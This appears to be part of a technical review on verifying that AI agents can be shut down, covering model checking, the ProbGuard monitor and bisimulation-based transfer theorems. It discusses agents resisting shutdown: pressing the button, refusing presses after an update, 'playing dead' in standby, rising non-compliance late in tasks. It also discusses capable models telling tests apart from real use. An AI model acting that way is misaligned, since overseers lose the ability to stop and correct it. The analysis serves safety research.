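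- **After 20 successful presses:** the learned probability of shutdown after a press is 1. But 20 successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Storm's answer is exact for the learned model and doesn't include this uncertainty.
- **After an update to the agent:** suppose the agent has obeyed 90 presses and then refuses ten in a row. The observed frequency of obedience is still 90%, although the updated agent may never obey. Koohestani mentions algorithms for changing environments, which could give recent behaviour more weight.

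On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the conversation to 6.1% in the last. A model with a single "running" state would estimate an average non-compliance rate of about 3.6% and underestimate the risk late in a task. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from the choice of states.

Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success, which assumes that the agent always chooses the actions most favourable to success. For an off switch, the engineer should instead use the minimum probability of shutdown. At the start of the gridworld, the maximum probability of shutdown is 0.5, but an agent that presses the button reduces the probability to 0. Even the minimum covers only actions that the agent has already tried.

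*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns its model before the agent is deployed, and the researchers analyse how many recordings this takes for a chosen error and confidence. They tested the monitor on simulated household agents and self-driving cars, not on shutdown. When the monitor prompted the household agents to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. ProbGuard adds a small probability to every step its designers consider valid, so that it doesn't treat rare steps as impossible. This would be a mistake for an off switch, because if the designers listed "running to off" as valid, the learned model would meet the requirement that shutdown stay possible even if the switch had never worked.

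In one long recording, each step depends on the previous one, which further complicates error analysis. Karagulyan (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, explains that bounds for such data usually contain constants that are unknown in practice, such as how quickly the effect of the starting point fades. Karagulyan proves a bound that replaces the unknown constant with an estimate from the data, for chains with finitely many states. This could help a monitor that has only one long recording, if its hand-made states behave like a Markov chain.

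For small tasks, an engineer can avoid learning from logs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a known model of the environment, queries the language model for its action in each reachable state, and gives the resulting Markov chain to Storm. If the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the chain contains no sampling error. In the gridworld, this would show whether the language model steps on the button, even in situations too rare to appear in a log. The method requires an agent without memory and few enough states to query one by one, and querying the language model takes most of the running time.

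### From a tested environment to a similar one

Tests and learned models describe the conditions under which the data was collected. Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a similar one. Their two main theorems measure closeness between environments and do not show that an agent that behaves similarly to a safe agent is also safe.

The first theorem, which the opening section described, covers every policy that comes close to the best achievable reward. It uses a *bisimulation* distance, under which two states are close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states:

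*d*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) = max<sub>*a*</sub> { *c*<sub>R</sub>|*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*) − *R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*)| + *c*<sub>T</sub>*W*(*P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*), *P*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*)) }.

Here *R* is the reward for action *a* and *P* gives the probabilities of the next states. The weights *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> add up to 1. *W* is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must be moved to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to the nearest state in the other.

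Take an agent with a standby mode from which it can wake with a probability of one in 1,000 at each step. Let *c*<sub>R</sub> be 0.1 and *c*<sub>T</sub> 0.9, let neither standby nor "off" bring any reward, and let the running state be at a distance of 1 from "off". The distance *d* from standby to "off" then satisfies

*d* = 0.9 × (0.999*d* + 0.001 × 1),

so *d* is about 0.009. Standby is very close to "off", so this is the "playing dead" exception, which the theorem excludes by assumption. It requires the two environments to be closer than some δ, and every unsafe state in the new one to be more than √δ away from every safe state.

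The theorem proves that a suitable δ exists, but Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. The distance is also slow to compute. In the worst case, doubling the number of states in both environments multiplies the time by more than 32. And the theorem applies only to an agent known to come close to the best achievable reward for a known reward function, a condition that language models do not usually meet.

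Their second theorem drops this condition and considers one fixed policy. For a language model, each state includes the list of numbers by which one of the model's layers represents the text so far, and each action is the next piece of text. The distance between the original environment and the new one is

½|*S*|*b*‖δ*S*‖ + ‖δ*T*‖,

where |*S*| is the number of states, ‖δ*S*‖ is how far their representations move in total, and ‖δ*T*‖ is the total change in the transition probabilities. The constant *b* limits how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes slightly. For small enough distances, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than *B* times the distance, with

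*B* = |*S*<sub>safe</sub>| × (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

|*S*<sub>safe</sub>| is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the other states that can still lead to a safe one. It is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before it shuts down.

This is strict even in a small example with 1,000 states, one of them safe, where *b* is 1 and λ is 0.99. Then *B* is 100 × 101 = 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by less than one percentage point, the distance must be below about one millionth. Even if no transition probability changes, the representations of all 1,000 states together may move by only about two billionths. A real language model can read far more than 1,000 different texts, and its value of *b* may be very large.

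The guarantee would also be weaker than an overseer needs. The first theorem limits the average time before shutdown, but designers could meet its definition of safety by giving the agent a tiny chance of shutting down at every step, whatever it did in the meantime. The second covers only the probability that the agent eventually shuts down, so the agent could resist for a long time first. Neither theorem covers further training of the language model, and Gunter and colleagues suggest developing a different distance for that case.

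They also expect the second theorem to become harder to apply as models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart and the bound will be weaker. But an engineer with access to the model can measure that separation directly, so she could find out how differently it represents its shutdown tests and its real work. The external judges' scores in ShutdownMod do not measure this difference.
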